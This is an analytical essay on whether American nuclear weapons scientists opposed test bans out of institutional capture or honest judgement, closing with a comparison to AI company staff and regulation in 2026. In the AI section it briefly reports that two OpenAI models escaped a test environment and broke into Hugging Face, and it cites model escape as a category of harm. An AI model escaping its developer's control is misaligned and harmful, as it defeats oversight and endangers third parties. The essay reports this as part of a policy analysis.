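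The difference between the laboratories also shrank with time. All the ban supporters from Los Alamos in the table had worked there by the early 1950s. Agnew, Kerr and Robinson, who later led the laboratory's weapons work, all opposed a comprehensive ban. Staff members' political leanings don't explain Livermore's reputation. Gusterson told Dreifus that he found many liberals at Livermore and that Los Alamos was "somewhat more Republican".

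### Two years among the designers

Gusterson's fieldwork is the best source on the scientists who never testified. Over two years in Livermore, he shared three houses with laboratory employees. In an interview with Caldicott, a physician and anti-nuclear campaigner, he said he went to a different church each Sunday and joined the laboratory's singles group and its basketball and baseball teams. He ate in the laboratory's cafeteria and asked each person he interviewed to suggest others. MIT News' *Nuclear weapons scientists' histories probed* (2002) reports that he eventually recorded more than 100 interviews about people's lives and careers.

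Gusterson's method of asking people for introductions tends to lead from one friend to another, and could easily miss someone isolated or unhappy. He also could not watch the secret work. He warned that neither life stories nor written surveys were objective, because memory keeps changing.

He met Democrats as well as Republicans, and people who had marched for civil rights or against the Vietnam War, although he had expected to find Reagan Republicans. About three-quarters of those he interviewed were active Christians, mostly from moderate churches. One former war protester, who had left graduate school when physics jobs were scarce, thought that conventional weapons were immoral because armies would actually use them, and that nuclear weapons would save lives by deterring war.

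Left-wing politics did not necessarily lead an insider to support a ban. A summary of Gusterson's account, published by McMaster University, describes "Sylvia", a Japanese-American warhead designer whose aunt had survived Hiroshima with radiation sickness. Sylvia called herself a feminist, said she had joined partly because big weapons frightened her, and thought suspending tests would be risky. In the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works If You Can't Test It?*, Gusterson recalls Kidder as Livermore's only public dissenter on testing. He overlooked DeWitt, but two dissenters is still very few among thousands of employees with such varied politics.

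Gusterson's explanation starts with how designers built their careers. They competed to propose new ideas, and review committees approved only a few for testing. A designer whose idea was chosen spent about 18 months preparing for the test. In the last weeks, people worked 70 or 80 hours a week and sometimes slept in their offices. In Nevada, crews lowered the device into a deep shaft with instruments that would measure the explosion a moment before it destroyed them. In a control room, the team watched needles flicker. Within hours, the ground usually collapsed into a crater, and some designers later went back to look at theirs.

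A young designer trained under experienced ones until he earned a test of his own. If the bomb worked as predicted, he had also proved himself to his colleagues, which is why Gusterson called tests a rite of passage. He also thought that each success strengthened the scientists' belief that people could control nuclear weapons. A test ban would therefore end the practice through which designers trained, won respect and reassured themselves. A designer might sincerely oppose a ban for those reasons, without considering the laboratory's budget.

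This is an interpretation, and Gusterson also offered a plainer one, that scientists like doing experiments. It does help explain why liberals and conservatives at Livermore agreed on testing but on little else.

### A survey of laboratory staff

Surveys of laboratory staff are rare. *Public Perspectives of Nuclear Weapons in the Post-Cold War Environment* (Jenkins-Smith, Herron and Barke, 1994) reports on a written questionnaire that 1,226 technical staff at four national laboratories answered between October 1993 and March 1994. They rated the importance of underground tests to the safety of nuclear weapons on a scale from 1 to 7, and their average was 4.2, slightly below the general public's 4.4. Members of the Union of Concerned Scientists, a group critical of nuclear weapons, averaged 2.4.

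Only 48% of the laboratory staff rated the importance of tests above the middle of the scale. The survey's opening summary overstates this as about half considering tests "extremely important". About two-thirds of the staff wanted less spending on developing and testing new weapons, even though 82% thought it important for the country to keep a nuclear arsenal. Opinion was more divided than the directors' testimony to Congress suggested.

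The survey provides little evidence about weapons designers. Two of the four laboratories, Pacific Northwest and Lawrence Berkeley, did not normally work on nuclear weapons, and Livermore declined to take part. Sandia paid for the study, and only 53% of the laboratory staff who received the questionnaire returned it. The United States had also stopped testing more than a year earlier, so some respondents may already have adjusted to not testing.

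Staff who trusted official sources on nuclear weapons tended to think the weapons more useful, while those who trusted outside critics tended to think them less useful. Together, these two kinds of trust accounted for about 19% of the variation in these views. Jenkins-Smith and colleagues could not show whether trust shaped opinion or the other way round.

### Did the laboratories choose believers or make them?

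Laboratory employees might favour testing because people with that view were more likely to apply, stay and win promotion, a process social scientists call selection. Or they might have arrived undecided and come to favour it on the job, which is conversion. A survey taken at a single time cannot distinguish the two.

Suppose a laboratory hires 100 people, half of whom favour a test ban, and ten years later only 20% of its staff do. This could happen without anyone changing their mind if 40 supporters and 10 opponents left, leaving 10 supporters among 50 people. It could also happen if nobody left and 30 supporters changed sides, leaving 20 among 100. A survey would show the same 20% support in both cases, although the laboratory had changed people's judgement only in the second.

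There is some evidence for conversion. The Los Alamos Study Group, an anti-nuclear organisation, reproduces a passage from Gusterson's book describing how Livermore reshaped its employees' fears and excitements as well as their beliefs. The same page quotes Donald King, an administrator who left the laboratory and joined the anti-nuclear movement. He thought most people had taken their jobs because they needed work and the pay was good, without giving the morality much thought. If he was right, most employees did not arrive with settled opinions, and something that happened later must explain why so few dissented. They may have changed their minds, or just got into the habit of keeping quiet.

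Gusterson told Dreifus that during his fieldwork he gradually absorbed the scientists' ease with the bomb and stopped having bad dreams about nuclear war. He did not become an advocate of testing, but living among the designers can evidently change how a person feels, even without a salary or a clearance.

Livermore's reversal after the Cold War is harder to explain by selection. In 1987 its managers insisted that they needed tests, and by 1995 the laboratory accepted that it could do without them. Even if one employee in twenty had left every year, about two-thirds of the 1987 staff would still have been there. Many people must have changed their minds or gone along with a policy they disliked, and probably both happened. In 1996 Gusterson told MIT News that the test ban had split Livermore by generation, with older scientists still convinced that bombs had to be exploded and younger ones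 more willing to trust simulation. The older scientists had built their careers on tests, but they also knew from experience how often a calculation could be wrong.

Selection may have been strongest in promotion. A physicist like Kidder could stay at Livermore for decades while contradicting its managers, but it is hard to imagine him becoming its director. The directors' shared reluctance to endorse a comprehensive ban could therefore reflect the kind of person who got the job as well as the pressures of doing it. York, Bradbury and Hecker each supported a comprehensive ban only after leaving the job, which suggests that the pressures mattered.

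For better evidence, researchers would need to ask recruits for their views before they started and every few years afterward, even if they resigned. They would also need to know who turned down a job or failed to get a clearance. To study promotion, they could compare the earlier opinions of people who became managers with those of equally qualified colleagues who did not. The answers would have to be anonymous, because scientists who had only learned to keep quiet would tell their director the same thing as those who had changed their minds.

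## Was this capture, or honest judgement by people who knew more?

York, Bradbury and Hecker each came out for a comprehensive test ban only after they had stopped directing their laboratories. A critic might say that leaving freed them to think clearly, while a defender might say they no longer had to worry about the weapons. People who knew the laboratories well disagreed about this, and some thought the scientists mattered less than the officials who chose which scientists to listen to.

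### Zuckerman's charge against the laboratories

Solly Zuckerman, an anatomist who became chief scientific adviser to Britain's Ministry of Defence in 1960, blamed the laboratories most bluntly. He called the weapons scientists "the alchemists of our times". Pugwash (1980), an international association of scientists working for disarmament, reprinted the article he wrote for The Times that January. He argued that the idea for a new warhead came first from a man in a laboratory, not from soldiers. The new warhead then needed a new missile, and the missile needed a new system to carry it. Military chiefs, he said, mostly passed the proposals on.

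In a passage Zuckerman quoted, York wrote that most of the arms race's main promoters drew much of their self-esteem from what they saw as an essential, "even a holy", cause, and that some had made up problems to fit the solutions they had spent their lives developing. This is close to a description of cognitive capture. But York found guilty people at every level of government and in every part of society. According to Arms Control Wonk's *The Wisdom of Herb York*, he also thought that rivalry between the armed services had produced six missile programmes where three would have done.

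Zuckerman's thesis met objections. Jeff McMahan, then a research student at Cambridge, reviewed Zuckerman's book *Nuclear Illusion and Reality* in the London Review of Books and complained that it often quoted authorities instead of giving reasons. Zuckerman replied that he had been directly involved and could assure readers that nobody had built the arsenals to meet rational requirements. McMahan had never said otherwise, and the reply was another appeal to authority. Albert Wohlstetter, a strategist who had worked at RAND, wrote in The New York Review of Books in 1985 that his study of where to base bombers began in 1951 with a question from the Air Force, and that it saved $9 billion because the job needed fewer aircraft. He was defending his own work, and he did not design bombs, but military customers evidently did ask questions of their own.

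Britain is a bigger problem for the thesis. Zuckerman remembered prominent scientists in British weapons laboratories opposing any ban on atmospheric tests. But the historian Richard Moore, in *The British Government, Nuclear Testing, and the Arms Race, 1961–1962*, found no strong lobbying for tests from the military or the atomic scientists when Britain agreed to resume testing. The government's main reason was to support the United States. In a 2023 talk, *‘So sophisticated and so barbarous’*, Moore added that even Aldermaston, the British weapons laboratory, worked to support a test ban. Zuckerman (1981), in *Britain and the bomb*, pointed out that Harold Macmillan, as prime minister, did not need the laboratories' consent to declare his support for a comprehensive ban. The American laboratories owed part of their power to the Constitution, because a president needed the votes of 67 senators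 for a treaty, and some of them would ask the laboratory directors first.

Zuckerman's own article contains another awkward case. In 1967 President Johnson asked a group that included York, Brown and Foster whether a defence against Soviet missiles would work and whether to deploy one. According to Zuckerman, they all said no, including Foster, who had directed Livermore, a laboratory that designed warheads for such systems. That September the administration announced a smaller missile defence anyway, saying it would protect the country against China.

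### What the directors said for themselves

The directors thought they had a responsibility that their critics lacked, because the laboratory that designed a warhead would have to answer for it if it failed. They had also seen secret test results and intelligence, and they believed that nuclear weapons had kept the great powers from fighting each other. A director who believed all this and kept quiet about his doubts about a test ban would have failed in his duty.

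The legal part of this defence is weaker for the early disputes. The laboratories vouched for new designs before they entered service, but Congress did not write the yearly assessments into law until 2002, when it required each director to say whether any weapon needed a nuclear test. Teller and Agnew had a professional duty and would have been blamed for a failure, but no such law applied to them.

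Agnew's record supports the claim that directors could put the country ahead of their customers. He told Mulkin that he had helped persuade President Kennedy to put electronic locks on American warheads, so that no one who seized them could set them off. The military fought the idea and took it as an insult to their integrity. In a talk printed in Los Alamos Science (1983), Agnew said scientists should ask whether their work might help their "fellow countrymen right now or in the future". Someone who thought this way could see weapons work as public service.

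The claim to know more is harder to accept because supporters of a ban made it too. In 1964 York and Jerome Wiesner, who had been Kennedy's science adviser, argued in print that national security did not require more tests. Zuckerman vouched for them, saying they had "all the facts at their disposal". Since both groups had secret knowledge, having it cannot settle the dispute between them.

### How officials chose their advisers

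A third explanation is that the scientists said what they thought, and officials chose the ones whose views helped their case to speak to the president. Strauss brought Teller and Lawrence to Eisenhower and left out Bradbury and York. Schlesinger got Agnew and Batzel two hours with Carter.

An official can mislead a president by choosing which scientists advise him, even if all of them are honest. Suppose that 10 of 100 qualified physicists oppose a ban. The chance that three advisers picked at random would all oppose it is less than one in a thousand, but an official who picks all three from those ten can give the president three sincere experts who all oppose the ban.

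Joel Primack and Frank von Hippel argued in *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, a chapter of their 1974 book, that officials who cannot judge technical questions rely on an adviser's politics as well as his science, so they tend to choose people who share their views. Presidents routinely picked science advisers this way, and Primack and von Hippel included the President's Science Advisory Committee, which shared Eisenhower's and Kennedy's interest in a test ban. Von Hippel later argued against tests himself, so his admission that his own side benefited from selection deserves some weight.

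Selection does not explain everything, because Carter wanted a ban and still appointed people who fought it. His defence secretary had directed Livermore. Donald Kerr, the official running the weapons programmes, came from Los Alamos. Palevsky and Gerich's *Interview with Duane Sewell* (2004) lists assistant secretary for defence programmes, a post in Kerr's department, among the jobs held by Sewell, a Livermore veteran. Few people outside the laboratories knew enough to oversee them, so a president who needed competent overseers was likely to get people who had learned the work there, whatever he thought about testing.

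The three accounts lead to different expectations.

| What to look for | If the laboratories drove policy | If the directors judged honestly and knew more | If officials selected the advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changing arguments | Designers find new reasons to keep testing | Arguments follow changes in weapons and treaties | Arguments follow what officials need |
| Errors | Favour new weapons and tests | Lean towards caution about weapons | Favour the official's policy |
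| Private doubts | Rare, because designers believe in the work | The same as public ones | Common, but they do not reach the top |
| Views after leaving the job | Soften with distance | Stay much the same | Stay the same, but new officials invite other people |
| Equally informed people without the job | Disagree with the laboratories | Agree with the laboratories | Disagree among themselves |

### Changing arguments

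Opponents of a test ban kept reaching the same conclusion for different reasons. They cited the promise of clean bombs in 1957, the risk of hidden tests in 1959, the needs of missile defence in 1963 and the reliability of ageing warheads in 1978. This could mean that none of these was the real reason.

But circumstances changed too. The 1963 treaty ended most fallout, so clean bombs no longer mattered much. Only a comprehensive ban, not a partial one, could threaten the reliability of warheads. Seismology also improved. An honest adviser would therefore have changed his arguments as well. Suppose that 90% of captured advisers and 70% of honest ones would change their arguments over twenty years. Someone who began by thinking capture and honesty equally likely would, after seeing the arguments change, raise the probability of capture from 50% to only about 56%.

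Supporters of a ban also changed their arguments. Pauling wanted to stop fallout, Rabi wanted to stop the Soviets from fixing a faulty warhead, Carter wanted to stop the spread of weapons, and Hecker came to value the treaty for freezing China's programme. When Latter's theory made hidden tests look easier, Bethe accepted the theory and argued instead that it would be difficult to dig an enormous hole in secret. He had good grounds, but an opponent could have described him as defending a fixed conclusion.

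A scientist's behaviour after his stated reason fails is more informative. Teller said outright that knowledge from testing should not be given up, so better seismometers could not have satisfied him. Brown supported the partial ban, then asked Carter to allow small tests under a comprehensive one. Both positions are consistent with an honest judgement of how each treaty would affect the weapons, but also with concern for his old laboratory.

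### Errors that pointed the same way

Both camps made mistakes that helped their case, but the directors had a respectable excuse for some of theirs. A false warning about a warhead leads to a few unnecessary tests, while a missed fault may leave the country with weapons that do not work. An honest director would therefore tend to exaggerate the danger of a ban, just as engineers build bridges stronger than their calculations require.

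Teller was also too hopeful about the clean bomb and the X-ray laser, which did not yet exist, and caution does not explain that. Opponents of a ban were pessimistic about what would happen to weapons without tests and optimistic about what more tests would achieve. Only a preference for testing explains both mistakes. This pattern is some of the better evidence for cognitive capture, although much of the optimism came from Teller, who was unusually optimistic.

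Supporters of a test ban had no comparable excuse when they overstated in 1958 how well tests could be detected. Kistiakowsky later said that predictions of the Soviet threat over twenty years had always been far-fetched. He was right about the bomber and missile gaps of the 1950s, but he forgot that McNamara had erred in the other direction by forecasting a growing American lead in missiles.

### What people said in private

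Teller promoted clean bombs in public while worrying privately about the Polaris warhead. In 1978 the directors' written advice on a three-year ban was much milder than the doubts the Joint Chiefs had cited. Livermore's worst failure was over the X-ray laser, when Batzel stopped the head of the weapons programme from correcting what Teller had told the government.

York is the best example among supporters of a ban. By his own account, he told Harold Brown privately that a comprehensive ban would not last, then went to Geneva to negotiate one. A diplomat may represent a policy he doubts, but a senator who heard only York's public case would have missed this important doubt.

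Comparing private and public statements works well for detecting advocacy but poorly for detecting cognitive capture, because a sincerely captured person says the same thing in both places. When The Spectator (1982) reviewed Zuckerman's book, it noted that every step in the arms race looked "eminently sane" to the people taking it. Each side tended to see the other's beliefs as a kind of faith. York wrote of a holy cause, and Agnew told Mulkin that opponents of nuclear power held beliefs that had "nothing to do with the facts". The historian Gregg Herken, writing in The New York Review of Books, thought the nuclear debate was mainly a contest between deeply held and often unstated beliefs. If he was right, asking whether the directors were sincere would not settle much.

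### Money, posts and reputations

After Agnew left Los Alamos, he remained a hawk although his new employer, General Atomic, sold reactors and had little to gain from weapons tests. That counts against the idea that he had opposed Carter's ban to protect his job. His views on reactors, however, changed quickly. He said that while at Los Alamos he had known nothing about gas-cooled reactors. After about two years at the only American company with one in operation, he was promoting its design and thought the reactor industry was doomed without new technology. He may have learned the facts, or he may have absorbed his employer's outlook, which would have felt the same to him.

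He noticed that people now trusted him less, and thought this was because his company might make a profit. Yet he also fondly remembered being free to move money between projects at Los Alamos. He was quicker to recognise private profit as an interest than to recognise the freedom and growth of an institution he loved as one.

In 2002 Agnew joined Garwin and others on the National Academy of Sciences committee which concluded that the United States could keep its existing weapons reliable under a test ban, given enough money. This was far from his advice to Carter, which shows that his earlier view was not fixed. By then the country had stopped designing new warheads and the stewardship programme was well funded, so he may have had good reasons to change his mind.

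Supporters of a ban had patrons as well. Presidents who wanted a treaty gave the science committee its access. From the 1970s the Ford Foundation paid for arms control centres at several universities, and scholars there had reason to find arms control important. Supporters could also win honours. Pauling received the Nobel Peace Prize for 1962, and Pugwash shared the 1995 prize with Joseph Rotblat, one of its founders.

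Pugwash also shows how a network can narrow opinion. Its January 1980 newsletter listed the partial test ban among the issues on which it had tried to influence decisions directly. When new missiles were planned for Europe, the newsletter described the reaction of Pugwash groups in many NATO countries as "uniform and immediate". That uniformity is a little worrying, as is the fact that none of thirteen laboratory directors publicly urged a comprehensive ban while in office. Pugwash's workshop on the missiles included a member of the Soviet Communist Party's Central Committee and other Soviet guests who could not easily contradict their government. The network did sometimes hear the other side. At the first American student Pugwash conference, in June 1979, Agnew debated nuclear weapons with Daniel Ellsberg, the former Pentagon analyst who had leaked the secret history of the Vietnam War.

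The two sides faced unequal pressures. A ban threatened the main work of Los Alamos and Livermore, while Bethe would have remained a Cornell professor with or without a treaty. Supporters risked their friends' good opinion and some of their influence, which can also bias judgement, but few of them were responsible for thousands of employees.

### People who knew as much but did not run a laboratory

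The fairest way to check for capture is to ask people with the same knowledge and less at stake. The answers differ by question. On hidden tests, Bethe and the 1966 experiment both supported the principle of Latter's theory, so the opponents of a ban had seen something that others had missed.

On reliability, most of the people who knew as much as the directors disagreed with them. Bradbury and Mark had spent decades in senior posts at Los Alamos when they signed the 1978 letter with Garwin. Agnew could answer that they had retired and had not worked on the latest warheads, but that objection would not have applied to Seymour Sack, the Livermore designer who joined the 1995 JASON study that found tests unnecessary.

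This makes it hard to argue that the reliability warnings came from superior knowledge. The directors probably believed them, and some were reasonable worries about losing good designers. But people who worked where a test was the best proof came to treat it as the only sufficient proof, which can fairly be called cognitive capture. The clean bomb episode is better explained by officials choosing which advice to pass on, since both laboratory directors had described the main drawback and Strauss did not pass it on. Zuckerman was right that designers often proposed weapons before anyone asked for them, but he gave too little weight to the officials, soldiers and senators who wanted to hear the proposals.

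### What the remedies could correct

Rival advisers were most effective against an official who controlled access to the president. Once Eisenhower had his own science committee, Strauss could no longer decide which physicists the president met. Primack and von Hippel describe the same remedy in pesticide policy. The Agriculture Department promoted farming and also regulated the chemicals farmers used. Several members of a National Academy committee on pesticides and wildlife were close to the department and the manufacturers, and the committee could publish nothing without unanimous agreement. Its report gave only two pages to the harm that farm pesticides did to wildlife. In 1962 Garwin read Rachel Carson's articles on DDT and pressed the president's science committee to investigate. The panel it set up included professors and a conservationist but nobody from the department or the industry.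 The following year the panel recommended phasing out the most persistent pesticides.

However, the committee acted only after a writer had raised the alarm, and Primack and von Hippel thought advisory committees rarely discovered new problems. The committee also tended to favour the presidents it served, who could dismiss it. Nixon abolished it in 1973, so Carter had no such committee when the directors came to see him. Outsiders could hardly judge its work. *The President's Science Advisers*, a 1965 article in the journal Minerva, complained that there was little evidence of the quality of the advice beyond a thin collection of reports. Rivalry between the two design laboratories helped Los Alamos catch Livermore's faulty laser measurements, but both laboratories wanted to keep testing, so neither had much reason to correct the other about testing.

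Only outside reviewers with full clearance could open the files and check the margin of each warhead. They were the best answer to a director who said that critics had not seen the evidence. But they still relied on the laboratories for data and on the government for their questions, as Mello complained about JASON, and they could not say how much risk a country should accept. Their biggest weakness was that their studies did not always arrive in time to affect a decision. JASON's study helped Clinton because it arrived a week before he decided. Carter had no such study in the summer of 1978, and the National Academy's study came out almost three years after the Senate had rejected the treaty.

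Former insiders could speak without a budget to defend, and they showed Congress that the experts were divided. But they were still bound by secrecy. York complained that people who knew some claims about the Soviets were baseless were "hamstrung" in answering them, because the real intelligence was classified. Former insiders' knowledge also went out of date, and each side could find one who agreed with it. In October 1999 senators could listen to Garwin, who supported the treaty, or Robert Barker, who opposed it.

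Zuckerman wanted political leaders to stop "seeking shelter" behind whichever experts took the harder line, and to take charge of the technical men. That is hard for a president with no training in physics, but some of the most useful questions didn't require any. Cyrus Vance, a lawyer, had asked Carter about the lack of routine stockpile tests.

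## How far does the case apply to people inside AI companies?

American politicians now rely on AI companies for technical advice much as their predecessors relied on Los Alamos and Livermore. Many writers have compared the two groups of experts, but most focus on the Manhattan Project rather than the later disputes over testing.

In *Why would anyone build it?*, Tallarita (2026) searched Richard Rhodes's history of the atomic bomb for the reasons scientists kept building something they thought could destroy civilisation. Some thought the discovery was inevitable, some feared that Germany would get there first, and some could not quite believe in the danger. Tallarita hears very similar reasons from AI developers and expects them to build superintelligent AI if it is possible. Common Dreams' *Those Who Build the Doomsday Machines* (2026) is more hopeful, concluding from the Manhattan Project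 that scientists have considerable influence and so a heavy responsibility. The test ban disputes support this only in part, since the scientists' influence depended heavily on which officials gave them access.

*Narratives as catalysts of catastrophic trajectories* is closer to the present case. It compares Teller, Strauss and the Air Force general Curtis LeMay with the heads of AI companies, including Sam Altman of OpenAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, but acknowledges that the modern leaders are more nuanced. This is quite a large concession, because Altman has talked publicly about the need to slow AI development, and Teller never said anything like that about testing.

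Critics object that AI is not much like a bomb. AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* argues that AI is a general-purpose technology, so policies copied from nuclear controls will disappoint. Gibbons (2026), in *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, also criticises the analogy but accepts one part of it, the danger of leaving enormous decisions to one person. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can decide to release a model that others may misuse. These criticisms mostly concern treaties and controls. The people who build AI can still face pressures similar to those on nuclear weapons scientists, even though the technologies differ.

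Loose comparisons can still mislead. Alex Zhao, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote that the Manhattan Project went ahead with its first test although its scientists thought they might ignite the atmosphere. *Nuclear physics of Alex Zhao's comment* points out that they had already checked and found that, even on pessimistic assumptions, burning air would lose energy at least 1.6 times as fast as it gained it. AI developers have no comparable calculation.

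### What AI company staff have asked for

On 28 July 2026, employees of several AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They feared that AI systems would soon do most AI research, and that progress might then become too fast for anyone to understand or control. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to slow the most advanced work. The statement had 1,224 signatures by the next day, according to Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*.

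The signatories included Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, and Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Both companies endorsed the statement, and Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports Altman saying that OpenAI had helped shape its wording. No serving director of Los Alamos or Livermore is known to have publicly urged a comprehensive test ban, so at first sight AI leaders look far more willing to accept limits.

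But the signatories asked only for the means to slow down later. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, said they did not want a pause (Nolan 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Nate Soares, who runs a research institute that has long warned of human extinction from AI, complained that the statement played down the danger. Mowshowitz thought the softer wording was worth accepting to get so many signatures. That wording also meant that the companies had to give up almost nothing, so the statement is weak evidence of how they would treat a promise that required large sacrifices.

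### Training runs and nuclear tests

Companies train an AI model by running thousands of chips for weeks or months on enormous amounts of data. Like a nuclear test, a large training run is expensive, takes long preparation, and shows engineers whether their ideas work. Governments could also cap its size, as the United States and the Soviet Union capped underground tests at 150 kilotons.

A rule that covered only public releases would resemble the partial ban of 1963. Companies could keep training stronger models and using them internally, much as the weapons laboratories kept testing underground, and the public would see less to worry about. Brandon Houghton of OpenAI gave this warning in a comment on the statement, which *Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) reproduces with the signatures. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had escaped from a test environment and broken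 into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Nolan, one was an internal prototype that OpenAI never meant to release, so a rule about releases would not have applied to it.

The comparison is weaker for a limit on training. A test ban left existing weapons in place, and factories could go on copying proven designs. But a training run makes the product a company sells, so a strict limit would be more like banning tests and new weapons together. It would threaten the income of a company that has to keep selling better models. AI companies have more to lose than Livermore did, so they would probably resist harder.

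### Does safety need the most advanced models?

Teller claimed that only more tests could make bombs cleaner. Some people in AI companies similarly argue that anyone who cares about safety should build the most capable models. One reason is that researchers cannot study a dangerous behaviour in a model too weak to show it. Advanced models can also help with the research. Alex Cloud of Anthropic wrote that Claude, the company's model, now runs experiments at a pace Cloud could never have managed alone. *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (Hashim, 2026) describes a political reason, Anthropic's long-standing theory that a leading company gains influence in Washington and can use it to argue for adequate rules.

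The clean bomb suggests a way to judge this argument. Designers largely achieved what Teller said they could, but the armed forces preferred lighter, dirtier warheads. So we should ask both whether advanced AI work can improve safety and whether companies choose the safer option when it slows them down.

Some staff at AI companies have described worrying pressures on safety work. Ethan Perez, who leads a team at Anthropic working on alignment (making AI systems do what their makers intend), said that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks. Grace Atwood, also at Anthropic, thought that safety across the industry got brief attention before the race resumed. OpenAI did pause some of its model training after the Hugging Face attack, which must have involved some sacrifice. But Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that OpenAI released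 a much more capable model, GPT-6 Astra, in early September. Around then, Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep "responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer".

Fallout mainly harmed people who had no say in buying the bomb, whereas an AI model that doesn't follow instructions also causes problems for the company's customers. AI companies therefore have a commercial reason to work on some kinds of safety, though probably not enough reason to prevent disasters that would harm everyone else. Teller did not think a pause in testing would help anyone make a cleaner bomb, but many AI safety researchers think a delay would help make AI safer. Zachary Kenton, who works on AI oversight at Google, wanted the option of gaining time so that safety research could make more progress.

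### Could anyone verify a pause?

Koonin (2026), in *Regulating AI Development*, makes a case against limits on AI development that resembles Teller's case against test bans. Nuclear programmes need special metals, large factories and tests that instruments can detect, whereas AI models are files that anyone can copy in seconds, and training one produces no seismic signal. Koonin says that training a 70-billion-parameter model on rented computers would look just like running a weather forecast, so an international agreement would restrain democracies and leave secretive governments free to cheat.

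The model in that example is small by current standards. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for every token (a fragment of text). With 15 trillion tokens, Koonin's model would need about 6 × 10²⁴ operations. A thousand advanced chips, each performing 400 trillion operations a second, could finish in about six months. A run 100 times larger would take 100,000 chips just as long and draw roughly 140 megawatts, more than 100,000 American homes use. Electricity companies can notice a site like that and satellites can photograph it, so small violations are the easiest to hide, as with nuclear tests.

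Koonin has a stronger point here, because detecting a data centre does not reveal what its chips are doing. Seismologists had a similar problem telling bombs from earthquakes, and their methods improved after the government paid for research. "Pacing the Frontier" asked for similar government support, so some of today's pessimism may reflect how little work anyone has done.

Cheating could be more rewarding with AI, though. A weapons designer usually needed several tests, each of which increased the risk of exposure, while one secret training run might produce a model that its owner could copy without limit. Researchers also keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computation, so a cap on computation might be safe one year and too loose the next.

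### Companies that help write their own rules

Kennedy and Clinton won support for test bans partly by promising the laboratories money and work. AI companies have gone further and started drafting legislation. On 16 October 2026 Politico published a confidential bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) summarises its terms. The government could block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Companies could pay the outside evaluators of their models, provided the payment did not depend on the results. The bill would also override some state laws.

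Hashim thought Anthropic's business interests had won. He called the company's draft bill much weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which was already before Congress, and said it might make dangerous models harder to stop than they are today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that some safety advocates were "viscerally angry".

Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal lobbying, replied that policymakers had wanted to see the company's published proposals written as a bill. He said the draft left out some things Anthropic wanted, partly because ideas such as Amodei's on pacing were too new to turn into legal language. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft need not contain everything a company wants, but he thought this one would be unacceptable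 even as a compromise. Anthropic said it would revise the bill.

Cimino's explanation is plausible up to a point. Amodei's essay may have been new, but Anthropic had called for a globally coordinated way to pause AI development on 4 June, more than four months before the leak. Historians of the test ban had to wait decades to compare the laboratories' public statements with their private writings. Here the comparison took months, and the private request was more modest than the public warnings. The difference could reflect capture, or a realistic guess about what Congress would pass. A better test would be whether Anthropic supports or fights a stricter bill with a real chance of becoming law.

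The White House has taken a voluntary approach. Koonin describes an executive order of June 2026 that set up a framework for companies to share their most advanced models with federal evaluators. The order explicitly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release. President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft, saying he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

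Outside reviewers with full access, such as JASON, were among the best remedies in the test ban dispute, and the laboratories did not hire JASON. AI companies would not pay federal evaluators either, but under a voluntary framework a company can decline to show them a model. The evaluators in Anthropic's draft could depend on the companies for their pay, and an evaluator who wants a contract renewed has a reason to be lenient. The draft's rule against payment by results would not remove that reason.

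The bargains also differ in what each side gets. The weapons laboratories received public money and accepted a real limit on their work. AI companies can raise their own money, so they stand to gain relief from state laws and from stricter federal ones instead. The June order does not require them to stop any training. In September, the legislators behind three state AI safety laws asked for more, calling on the companies to agree at once on a framework for pacing their work (New York State Assembly, 2026).

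### Five differences that matter

Weapons designers earned salaries, while many AI employees also own shares in their companies. Axios reports that about 40% of the stock market is now tied to expectations about AI, so a serious slowdown could cost some of these people a fortune. Companies can also use shares to discourage criticism. In 2024 OpenAI dropped a clause in its exit agreements that could have cancelled the vested shares of people who refused to sign. The agreements included a promise not to criticise the company. Altman said OpenAI had never used the clause. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused to sign, had expected to lose most of his family's wealth. The threat of losing shares worked rather like the threat of losing a security clearance in the 1950s.

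AI companies also have more competitors than the weapons laboratories did. Los Alamos and Livermore were rivals, but a president could stop both with one order. AI companies compete with one another and with Chinese developers whom no American president controls, so a company can truthfully say that stopping alone might achieve little. Its refusal to stop alone is therefore poor evidence of capture. The American government does have some power over the companies at home. Nolan reports, for example, that Anthropic had to suspend two of its models for several weeks in 2026 to comply with export controls.

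AI is also useful to ordinary people. Koonin expects opposition to limits to come from doctors, farmers and programmers, not from weapons scientists, so politicians will hear from many people besides insiders. These users can test for themselves whether a released model works, which no outsider could do with a warhead, but they cannot test a model that a company keeps to itself.

Secrecy rules are also weaker at AI companies. A weapons designer who published the details of a warhead risked prison, while AI employees are bound mainly by contracts. At Livermore, only Kidder and DeWitt are well known for challenging the laboratory's position on testing while they worked there. Elizabeth Edwards-Appell, a manager at Anthropic, publicly called it "insane and suicidal" to build AI smarter than humans without knowing how to control it or having international rules. Even so, 267 of the 1,134 signatures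 in akrolsmir's copy were anonymous, although OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the statement.

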